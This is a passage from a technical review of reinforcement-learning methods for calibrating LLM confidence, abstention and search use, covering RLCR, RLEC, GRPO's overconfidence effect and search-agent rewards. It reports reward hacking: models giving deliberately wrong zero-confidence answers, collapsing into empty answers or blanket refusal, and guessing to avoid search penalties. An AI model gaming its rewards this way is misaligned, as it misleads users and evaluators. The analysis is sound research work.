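| Training | Answered | Right | Right among answers given | Wrong drafts judged reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format rewards only | 99.8% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 28% |
| With reflection reward | 100% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 19% |
| With abstention reward | 93.5% | 84.3% | 90.2% | 20% |
| With both | 93.8% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 11% |

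The abstention reward accounts for nearly all the improvement in the answers given, while both rewards made the reflections less likely to approve a wrong draft. Although the model trained only on school maths, it abstained more often on harder problems in MATH, from 3% at the easiest level to 32% at the hardest. On GSM8K and three other test sets, 78–83% of its abstentions were on questions that it failed in all 64 further attempts. Some of the supplementary results need checking, because the starting figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B are identical to those for Llama 3.1 8B on all four tests.

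Like KARL, REIN penalizes guessing only lightly, which helps to prevent blanket refusal. Under its accuracy and abstention rewards alone, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once the chance of being right exceeds about 4%, if the other 15 responses are all attempts to answer. Such a low threshold suits a maths tutor better than a medical adviser. A trainer who needs a threshold of 80% or 90% can't get it from this reward, and the experiments that set such thresholds directly are the ones in which models stopped answering.

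## Training a stated confidence and setting the threshold later

In Che and colleagues' fix, the model answers every question, and a program withholds the answers whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Anyone can change the threshold later, from 80% to 90% for example, without retraining the model. Che and colleagues computed the score by applying a formula to the network's activity. Most other methods train the model to write its own score, so the reward has to be highest when the model reports its confidence honestly.

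### A reward for honest numbers

A scoring rule converts a stated probability and an outcome into a score. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Some plausible rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and an answer has a 30% chance of being right. The average penalty is 0.42 for stating 30% but only 0.30 for stating zero, so the model has an incentive to understate its confidence. Squaring the difference, as the Brier score does, removes this incentive.

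Damani and colleagues built RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards) on the Brier score. For a stated confidence q, the reward is

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, this gives:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
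| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

In general, if the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The squared term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

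The second result means that a model can't do best under RLCR by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong with zero confidence, as it can under a pure Brier reward. Such an answer earns 0, which is less than an honest attempt with any chance of success earns on average. On hard questions, however, the difference is small. Raising the chance of being right from 1% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the average reward, compared with 0.09 under a right-or-wrong reward. Che and colleagues' version, which counts correctness double, adds 0.10.

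### When a wrong answer pays better

Log loss is another proper scoring rule. If q is the stated confidence, the penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so confident errors are penalized much more than under the Brier score. If a right answer also earns 1 point, an attempt with a 30% chance of success and an honestly stated confidence averages 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still scores 0, so an honest attempt does better only when its chance of success is above about 65%.

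The theorem therefore requires that, at every stated confidence q, the bonus for a correct answer be at least as large as the extra calibration penalty for being right instead of wrong. For the Brier score, this extra penalty is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For log loss, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

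Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a guessing game. Qwen2.5 7B was given up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one. With log loss, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, log loss lowered accuracy only from 62.1% to 59.5%.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* found the collapse on ordinary datasets too. The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B after training with either a right-or-wrong reward or a reward that combines a correctness bonus of 1 with a calibration term of varying weight. The HotpotQA version removes two paragraphs at random.

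| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Brier, weight 2 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Log loss, weight 1 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Log loss, weight 0.19 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |

Doubling the weight of the Brier score makes deliberate errors increase the expected reward whenever p is below 50%. On HotpotQA, the model lost over half its correct answers to hard questions but less than a sixth of those to easy ones, as the theory predicts. Accuracy recovered with the smaller log-loss weight, under which deliberate errors increase the expected reward only when p is below about 1.3%. On Big-Math, a flawed reward did little visible harm, so one successful run doesn't prove that a reward is safe.

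Two earlier methods had no correctness bonus. *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) first trained a model by imitation on measured success rates and then used a Brier-based reward. *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) used log loss with a cap on extreme values. When Damani and colleagues applied a pure Brier reward to whole responses, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Following *Rewarding Doubt*, they then applied the reward only to the part of the response that discusses and states confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the AUROC was 0.53, so the stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. These tests used adaptations that started from a model already trained for accuracy, so they are weak evidence of how the original methods perform in their own settings.

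### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, two-thirds of which lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong and then stated its confidence. The HotpotQA results below come from questions with both needed paragraphs present. The other six test sets cover trivia, obscure facts, maths, science and common sense.

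| Model | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model that judges its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Abstention reward | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
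| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward stated near-certainty in almost every answer, so its ECE is roughly its error rate. RLCR corrected this but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. Its ECE of 0.03 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always stated 62% confidence would do at least as well. That model would have a worse Brier score, though, at 0.24 compared with 0.21 for RLCR. The improvement was larger on questions with paragraphs missing, which give the model a visible reason for doubt. On these, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.50 and 0.54 for the right-or-wrong reward.

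An average ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is still large. RLCR got 12.1% of SimpleQA's obscure questions right, with an ECE of 0.34, and 91.3% of CommonsenseQA's easy ones, with an ECE of 0.30. If it was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a much smaller rise than the rise in accuracy. The right-or-wrong model had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, because it is usually almost certain of its answers and most of them were right on this easy test.

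The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the written analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the right-or-wrong model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also worked on OLMo-2 7B, with an ECE of 0.09 against 0.38, but less well on Qwen3 8B, with 0.23 against 0.36.

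A separate experiment trained the model on 15,000 maths problems. Averaged over three maths tests, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy (72.7%, compared with 72.9%). The second model, which judged answers, separated right from wrong better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. The RLCR model matched that AUROC after learning to imitate 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, but its accuracy on non-maths questions was then 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that stage. This model often found the right answer but wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt warning against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

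The comparison with abstention is narrower than the table suggests. The abstention model was rewarded 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error, which is equivalent to an error penalty of λ = 1. Damani and colleagues then told it never to abstain and asked it to state its confidence, which its training had not rewarded. They argue that abstention training teaches a model only whether its confidence is above one threshold, and that a model that abstains on hard questions stops practising them. Both points are plausible, but the test doesn't measure which model is more useful when each is used as it was trained.

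### One reward for every threshold

Training a model to state its confidence is closely related to training it to abstain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived a confidence reward by averaging an abstention reward over all thresholds. Suppose a program shows an answer only if its stated confidence q is above a threshold τ, and the answer then earns 1 − τ if right and −τ if wrong. Averaged over every τ from 0 to 1, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2. Doubling these gives 2q − q² and −q², which are the RLCR rewards. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, and whoever uses the model can choose the threshold later.

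A trainer who expects users to set high thresholds can give those thresholds more weight in the average, and the result is still a proper scoring rule as long as every threshold has some weight. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves a converse, that every reward that gives no advantage to misstating confidence or answering wrongly on purpose is a weighted average of this kind, sometimes with a fixed bonus for a correct answer.

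The weighting also determines which mistakes are penalised more. Under the Brier score, overstating confidence by 20 points lowers the expected reward as much as understating it by 20. One alternative gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which puts more weight on high thresholds. If the true chance is 50%, stating 70% lowers the expected reward about 1.7 times as much as stating 30%. In most of the experiments, rewards that penalised overstatement more heavily produced less overconfident models. But the 3B model trained with this alternative had an accuracy of 29.2% on hard DeepMath problems, compared with 39.8% for RLCR, so I would start with the Brier score and change it only if the results call for it.

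Wu and colleagues tested the Brier version on Qwen3-4B, trained on competition maths. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the model got 39.5% right, with an AUROC of 0.90 and a Brier score of 0.16. The same model trained with a right-or-wrong reward got 36.1% right, with an AUROC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.52. The evidence for their claim that this skill carries over to new subjects is mixed. On SimpleQA, training raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, so the model got better at ranking its answers. But only 5.8% of those answers were right, and the Brier score of 0.34 was worse than a model would get by always stating 50%.

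They also found a confidence score that the model doesn't have to write out. They trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward as a response unfolds. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the critic's prediction at the end of a response estimates the chance that the answer is right. On BeyondAIME this estimate had the best Brier score of all, 0.14, but on SimpleQA it scored 0.53, much worse than the stated confidence.

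### How GRPO can push confidence to extremes

Even with a proper scoring rule, the training method can make a model overconfident. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict chance events with log loss as the penalty. In an artificial test, each question belonged to one of 20 categories, and each category had its own fixed probability of a "yes". With standard GRPO, the model learned to state 1% for every category below 50% and 99% for every category above it, and its ECE was 0.24. The ECE was at most 0.005 with PPO, RLOO (which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group) or GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

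Dividing by the spread of rewards within each group of responses can make a model overconfident. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. Raising a forecast by one percentage point improves its log score by about 0.0125 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.05 if it doesn't. The first outcome is four times as likely, so the two effects cancel on average and the forecasts stay near 80%. But every response in a group faces the same outcome, so the rewards are spread about four times as widely in groups where the event doesn't happen. Dividing by that spread makes the two effects equal in size. The upward push still comes four times as often, so the forecasts climb towards certainty.

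The result held for a real language model. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a cell, using data from laboratory experiments. The ECE was 0.29 with standard GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other methods. All the methods, including standard GRPO, were about equally good at predicting which outcome was more likely, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the miscalibration.

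The same distortion can affect confidence in ordinary answers. If a model gives the same answer in all its responses to a question, those responses are either all right or all wrong, and only the stated confidence varies. Damani and colleagues left the division out of RLCR, following *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025).

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and news headlines published before each forecast. The reward was the Brier score alone. That is safe here because the question fixes the event to forecast, so the model can't score well by choosing an answer that is clearly wrong and giving it low confidence. The researchers showed the model each question once, in chronological order, and tested it on 1,265 later questions. With standard GRPO,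 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share was 7.9%, but some responses switched between English and Chinese or broke down into gibberish. Penalizing such text made it less common.

Training the model without the division on more than 100,000 questions, most of them synthetic, lowered its Brier score from 0.215 to 0.192 and its ECE from 0.089 to 0.054. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 0.202 and 0.093. Market prices were much better than both models, at 0.151 and 0.043. The training therefore made a fairly small model's probabilities more useful, even though each question had only one noisy outcome.

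### Telling the model which threshold to use

A program that withholds low-confidence answers is an extra part to build and maintain. Wu and colleagues first tried to do without one by putting a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt and setting the error penalty to match. But the trained model abstained at about the same rate whatever the threshold, even when it was zero. Mohamadi and colleagues also got disappointing results when they tried to train one model on varying penalties.

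He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure largely to the same division in GRPO. When a group has only two kinds of outcome, the division cancels the size of the penalty and so removes almost everything that distinguishes one threshold from another. Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division, but then an error at a threshold of 99% carries a penalty of 99 points and can outweigh the rest of the batch. They therefore multiply all rewards at threshold τ by (1 − τ)ᵇ and raise b from 0 to 1 during training. At b = 0 the rewards are 1, 0 and −λ, and the large penalties teach the model to tell thresholds apart. At b = 1 they are 1 − τ, 0 and −τ, which are more stable. The scaling does not change the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

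Both changes mattered. The 4-billion-parameter model again ignored the threshold when the researchers restored the division or fixed b at 1. When they fixed b at 0, its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With the full method, averaged over eight test sets, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% and accuracy among the answers given from about 68% to 81%. A single model can therefore learn to follow a stated threshold, though its average accuracy was still nine points below the 90% threshold.

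He and colleagues also trained RLCR models and used a program to apply each threshold to the models' stated confidence. Each score below is the average reward (1 − τ, 0 or −τ per question) over ten thresholds τ from 0 to 0.9. Pooled scores weight every question equally, and the others weight every test set equally.

| Training | 4B, pooled | 4B, by test set | 30B, pooled | 30B, by test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
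| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.195 | 0.088 |
| RLCR | 0.235 | 0.173 | 0.236 | 0.146 |
| RLEC | 0.214 | 0.153 | 0.261 | 0.188 |

RLCR did better at 4 billion parameters and RLEC at 30 billion. Nearly all of RLEC's lead at 30 billion comes from two test sets of obscure facts, on which both models scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. When the two models answered the same share of questions, they had similar error rates. RLEC's advantage therefore seems to come from a better threshold rather than better recognition of errors, and a trainer might recover some of it by adjusting RLCR's threshold on spare questions. However, the RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 10 points, which limits how finely its threshold can be adjusted. RLEC could be adjusted in one-point steps and could reach a lower share of questions answered.

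### Confidence in single claims

A single confidence score isn't enough for a long answer, which may contain nine correct claims and one invented one. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to address this, trained Llama 2 7B to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" in its paragraphs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded texts that helped a simulated reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions. This method rewards useful confidence statements, but only on the points those questions cover.

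Scoring every claim separately requires a verdict on each one. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues trained a model to state a confidence for each step of a maths solution, using only the correctness of the final answer as feedback. In one version, they multiplied the step confidences and applied the Brier reward to the product. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, which may be about right for the whole solution even if the individual confidences are far too high. In the other version, they applied the reward to the lowest step confidence. To reach 11%, the model then has to assign 11% to its weakest step, which encourages it to find the likely mistake.

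With GPT-5 as the judge of individual steps, the AUROC on BeyondAIME rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the minimum. The calibration error with the minimum was still 0.26. The critic was no use for this purpose because its estimate tended to fall when the model noticed a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead want the confidence attached to each sentence to match how consistently the model makes that claim when it answers repeatedly, which they call faithfulness. Their method, RLMF, also asks the model to predict how faithful its confidence scores are. If a response is more faithful than the group average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by a factor between 1 and 2, which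 is highest when the prediction is accurate. For example, if the model predicts 0.9 and the response scores 0.5, the factor is 1 + 1 − 0.4² = 1.84.

After training on 2,000 factual questions, Qwen3 8B averaged 0.83 out of 1 for faithfulness on ten datasets, compared with 0.54 before training and 0.51 after reinforcement learning without the extra factor. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding scores were 0.84, 0.60 and 0.77. A second model then turned the confidence numbers into phrases such as "probably", with little loss of faithfulness.

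As with An and Xu's method, a model that always repeats the same misconception can still score well. Liu and colleagues include smaller rewards for correctness and ordinary calibration to limit this. Even so, Llama's consistency predicted its correctness less well after RLMF (Brier score 0.26) than after reinforcement learning without the extra factor (0.20). A reward based on correctness is the better choice for deciding which claims to withhold.

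### Choosing between confidence and abstention

Training a confidence report makes most sense when different users need different thresholds, when nobody has settled on one yet, or when the threshold is high. It also avoids the collapse into refusal, and RLCR's results suggest that it lowers accuracy only slightly. The trainer should use the Brier score with a correctness bonus at least as large, not divide by the standard deviation, and check the AUROC as well as the ECE. The trainer should also test the stated confidence on held-out questions from the intended use before a program relies on it, because on unfamiliar questions, answers given 80% confidence may be right much more or less than 80% of the time.

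Training abstention is simpler when the model's words go straight to a reader, one moderate threshold suits everyone, and the starting model already meets that threshold on a reasonable share of questions. RLEC may be a compromise for applications that need adjustable abstention without a separate program. So far, the evidence for it comes from one research group and two models of the same family.

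Confidence reports are least helpful when a question has no answer. A model could guess the name of the first woman on Mars, state 0% confidence, and receive no penalty under the Brier score. A program that applies a confidence threshold would withhold the guess, but the user wouldn't learn that no woman has been to Mars. For such questions, the trainer has to reward replies that explain why there is no answer.

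## Training a model to search when its own knowledge runs out

A program that withholds low-confidence answers leaves the user with nothing, even when a search agent could find the missing fact in an encyclopedia. OpenAI's WebGPT, an early search agent from 2021, learned to use a text-based web browser by imitating people and was then trained further on people's preferences between its answers. Human demonstrations are expensive to collect. Since 2025, many researchers have trained search agents with little more than a right-or-wrong reward for the final answer. These agents learn to search, but a search does not necessarily mean that the agent has detected a gap in its knowledge.

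### Learning to search from outcomes alone

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that later work often builds on. The model first reasons in writing about the question. To search, it writes a query between two special markers. A program detects the closing marker, pauses the model, sends the query to a search engine and inserts the top three passages into the text. The model then continues with another query or a final answer, up to a fixed number of turns. It gets a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Nobody labels which questions need a search or shows the model what a good query looks like.

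The text of each attempt mixes the model's own words with passages it retrieved. Training makes the text of successful attempts more likely, so including the retrieved passages would also teach the model to write encyclopedia passages. Jin and colleagues therefore leave them out of the update. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 43.1% accuracy across seven test sets with this masking and 34.3% without it.

Search becomes more common during training because attempts that use it succeed more often. Jin and colleagues mostly used PPO, but the effect is easiest to see with a group of attempts in GRPO. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard question. Five answer from memory, and one of those is right. Three search first, and two of those are right. The average reward is 0.375, so the average advantage is +0.29 for attempts that searched and −0.18 for the others, and training makes searching more likely.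 In Search-R1, the number of searches rose during training, and most of the improvement in reward came once the model was searching often. *ReSearch* (2025) also trained a search agent this way, using GRPO and no worked examples of reasoning.

Training the model to search worked much better than simpler methods. An untrained model of the same size got 30.4% of questions right when given one set of search results per question, and one trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine got 27.6%.

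### Free search becomes a habit

Search-R1's prompt allows the model to search if it finds that it lacks knowledge, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it searches. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen et al., 2025) tested the released 7B model and found that it searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) trained three models with GRPO and a reward for accuracy alone, and all three searched on every question they could answer unaided. In one such run, attempts without a search had almost disappeared by step 50.

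The reward explains why the model searches even when it already knows the answer. On a question it knows well, attempts with and without a search all receive a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't discourage the unnecessary search. On harder questions, attempts with a search score higher, so training reinforces searching. Because the same weights handle both kinds of question, the habit spreads to the easy ones, as refusals did in Che and colleagues' experiments.

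To test whether a model recognises its own ignorance, a trainer has to compare how often it searches on questions it can answer from memory and on questions it can't. If a model checks a source before every answer, it looks up the capital of France as readily as an obscure chemist's birthday, so the trainer can't tell from its searches what it knows.

### What a search is worth

Suppose that the error penalty is λ = 4, so the answer threshold is 80%, and that the model is 60% sure of its answer. Answering would earn 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 point on average, so without a search the model should abstain and earn 0. Now suppose that a search settles the matter 70% of the time, leaving the model 95% sure, and that the model abstains otherwise. An answer with a 95% chance of being right earns 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75 points, so the search is worth

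0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 points.

The model should search if doing so costs less than that. The same calculation applies to consulting another model.

Much of this value depends on abstaining when the search fails. If the model gave its 60% guess in those 30% of cases instead, the average value of a search would fall by 0.3 points to 0.225. The value also depends on how well the model judges what it finds. If its answers after an apparently successful search were right only 75% of the time, each would lose 0.25 points on average. The search would then be worth −0.175, and the model would do better to abstain without searching.

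Searching helps a model less when it is already confident enough to answer. At 90% confidence, answering immediately earns 0.5 points. If a failed search leaves that confidence unchanged, searching first earns 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675 points, a gain of 0.175. With a 0.3-point penalty per search, searching would therefore make sense at 60% confidence but not at 90%.

Under a right-or-wrong reward, the 60% guess is worth 0.6 points. If the model still guesses after a failed search, searching first is worth 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845 points. The gain is 0.245, less than half the gain at λ = 4. Training with this reward and a realistic penalty for searching would produce too few searches for uses in which errors do a lot of harm, while training without a penalty would produce too many.

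### How a model can game a search penalty

The obvious way to discourage habitual searching is to penalize each search. Lin and colleagues tried subtracting 0.05 points per search from the reward for a correct answer, with 0 for a wrong one. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B fell from 38.1% to 33.2%, because the model also skipped searches it needed. This happened even though the penalty seems too small to discourage a useful search. A model that is right 60% of the time after one search earns 0.57 on average, while a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2. But the reward doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the model can avoid the search penalty by guessing.

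Standard GRPO probably makes the problem worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels out the size of the search penalty, as it does with error penalties. If all eight attempts at an easy question are right and four of them used one search, a penalty of 0.05 points discourages searching as strongly as a penalty of 0.5 would. The model can then also become less likely to search on questions it can't answer from its own knowledge.

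Tang and colleagues saw a more extreme version when they applied a fixed penalty to searches. The number of searches dropped sharply, accuracy fell below the level reached without the penalty, and the run collapsed at around step 250. A falling search count therefore doesn't show that a model has learned when to search.

Lin and colleagues' method, AdaSearch, separates deciding whether to search from answering the question. They first train the model to answer questions both from memory and with search, using a different prompt for each. They then sample several answers from memory to each training question and label the question as known if at least half are right. Next, they train the model to reason about whether it can answer from memory, and it gets a reward if its conclusion matches the label. In use, the model reaches this conclusion first, and a program uses it to choose the memory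 prompt or the search prompt.

The next table gives their results for Qwen2.5 3B, averaged over seven test sets. The middle column shows how often the model avoided an unnecessary search, and the last column shows how often it was right when it didn't search.

| Training | Right overall | Known questions answered without a search | Right when it didn't search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0% | Almost always searched |
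| Charge of 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 76.8% | 36.1% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 53.4% | 45.0% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 68.8% | 45.1% |

AdaSearch taught the two 3B models tested to skip searches much more successfully than it taught them to recognise what they didn't know. They made 34–38% fewer searches than with Search-R1 and lost about two points of accuracy, but more than half of the answers they gave without searching were wrong. Exact matching somewhat overstates this error rate, but even an answer with a 45% chance of being right loses 1.75 points on average at λ = 4.

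### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

IKEA, a 2025 method, gives the model a bonus for reaching a correct answer with fewer searches. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) explains that the bonus shrinks steadily as the number of searches approaches a maximum, and that a wrong answer earns a small reward if the model searched. With the developers' settings, a correct answer earns 1.6 points without a search, 1.4 after one, 1.2 after two and 1 after three. A wrong answer earns 0.05 points if the model searched and 0 if it didn't.

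These rewards strongly favour answering from memory. An answer from memory with an 80% chance of being right earns 1.28 on average. A search earns slightly less, 1.265, even when it raises that chance to 90% and so halves the risk of error. At λ = 4, the same search would raise the expected score from 0 to 0.5.

The developers also trained on equal numbers of easy questions, which the starting model had answered correctly from memory at least once in several attempts, and hard ones, which it had always got wrong. Training a 3B model on easy questions alone cut the average number of searches from 1.07 to 0.49, and training on hard ones alone raised it to 1.44. Removing the consolation reward cut the average to 0.89. The model was less accurate in all three cases, although two of the reported accuracy averages include scores, 0.35% and 0.21%, that appear to have misplaced decimal points. If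 so, accuracy fell by only two or three points in those two cases.

IKEA's developers report that a 7B model made half as many searches as Search-R1 and was five points more accurate. But fewer searches don't necessarily mean that a model has learned when to search. Of the four models they trained, three searched almost exactly once per question, whether the question was easy or hard. Only the 7B model that started from an instruction-tuned version searched less on easy questions, averaging 0.67 searches on those and 1.14 on hard ones. Later comparisons have mostly not reproduced the gain in accuracy. When Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on two 3B models, IKEA was about three points less accurate than Search-R1. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, found IKEA one point more accurate at 3B and about one point less accurate at 7B.

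*R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as internal (from memory) or external (from a search). The model learns this format by imitating about 800 of its own correct responses. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns 1 point, and the correct responses that used the fewest searches earn a bonus. The bonus grows with the variation in search counts across the group of responses, up to a cap, and is zero if they all used the same number. Unlike a fixed penalty for searching, this compares a response only with the model's other correct responses to the same question. However, a response that reaches the right answer by a lucky guess can still earn the bonus if the other correct responses searched.

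Song and colleagues also try to expand what the model knows. A second model rewrites successful searches as reasoning that includes the facts without a search, and the main model learns to imitate that reasoning. This could also encourage the model to answer from memory when it has only half learned the facts.

On four sets of questions that require combining facts, R1-Searcher++ averaged 1.61 searches per question, compared with 2.30 for R1-Searcher, an earlier version trained without these additions. A language model judged 55.2% of R1-Searcher++'s answers correct, compared with 52.9% for R1-Searcher. But the earlier version's answers had slightly more word overlap with the reference answers on three of the four sets, so accuracy was probably about the same. Removing the bonus raised the number of searches from 1.74 to 1.91 on one test set and from 2.06 to 2.37 on another, so the bonus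 explains only part of the drop in searches.

SAAS, the method of Tang and colleagues, measures the knowledge boundary directly, by having the model attempt each training question four times with search switched off and four times with it on. What happens next depends on the results:

- If at least two of the four attempts without search are right, the question counts as known, and each search costs 0.05 points.
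- If none of those is right but at least one attempt with search is, the question needs a search. Only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt cost points.
- In all other cases, searches are free.

Tang and colleagues penalize searching only when the answer is fully correct, and they add this penalty only after training on accuracy alone stops improving the model. This way, the model learns to search effectively before it learns to search less. Applying the penalty from the start lowered a 3B model's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. They also repeatedly measure which questions the model can answer without searching, because this changes during training. In one run, the share of such questions rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When they instead labeled the questions once before training, the 3B model's accuracy fell to 42.8%.

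The next table compares each method with a search agent trained without that method's additions. All figures are for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and come from the methods' own developers. The test sets and grading differ between rows, so only figures in the same row can be meaningfully compared.

| Method | Right: before → after | Searches per question: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IKEA | 45.0% → 50.1% | 1.85 → 0.91 |
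| R1-Searcher++ | 52.9% → 55.2% | 2.30 → 1.61 |
| SAAS | 50.2% → 48.7% | 2.94 → 0.97 |

SAAS has the best evidence that a model learned when to search, because Tang and colleagues separately measured how often models searched on questions they could already answer. The 7B model went from searching on all of these questions to searching on 46%, and the figures for the other two models were 61% and 48%. This is a real improvement, but the models still made many unnecessary searches.

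SAAS's definition of a known question also suits low error penalties better than high ones. If the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly from memory, at least two of four attempts will be right 82% of the time, and the training will then discourage searching. But at λ = 4, searching in the earlier example was worth 0.525 points at that same level of confidence. A trainer could require all four attempts to be right, which would happen only 13% of the time. Tang and colleagues found that this stricter rule lowered the 3B model's accuracy to 43.0%, but they didn't score the models with a penalty for errors.

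IKEA, R1-Searcher++ and SAAS all score an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so the model still does best by guessing when a search finds nothing useful. Huang, Tang and colleagues found that 16% of Search-R1's responses and 13% of IKEA's didn't rely on the retrieved text, although some of these may have been correct answers from memory.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied how access to search affects models on questions that no search can answer, such as who won a World Cup that hasn't taken place. They built a set of nearly 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves by topic and length. For example, they paired "How many eggs do tigers lay?" with an answerable question about the number of cubs. The unanswerable questions concern unknown facts,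 rest on false premises or leave out necessary details.

Their measure, tokens per correctness, divides the weighted total of tokens and searches across all responses by the number of correct responses. An abstention counts as correct if the question has no answer. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each token it reads as 0.25 and each search as 500. A model that makes two searches per question, reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 would total 1,800 per question, or 3,000 per correct response if 60% of its responses are correct. The measure rises when extra searches increase the total by a larger percentage than they increase the number of correct responses.

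Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the average abstention rate on unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%. They report these changes as a relative gain of 24.0% and a relative loss of 12.8%. One small model, Hermes3 3B, accounts for much of the loss, as its abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell by only 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

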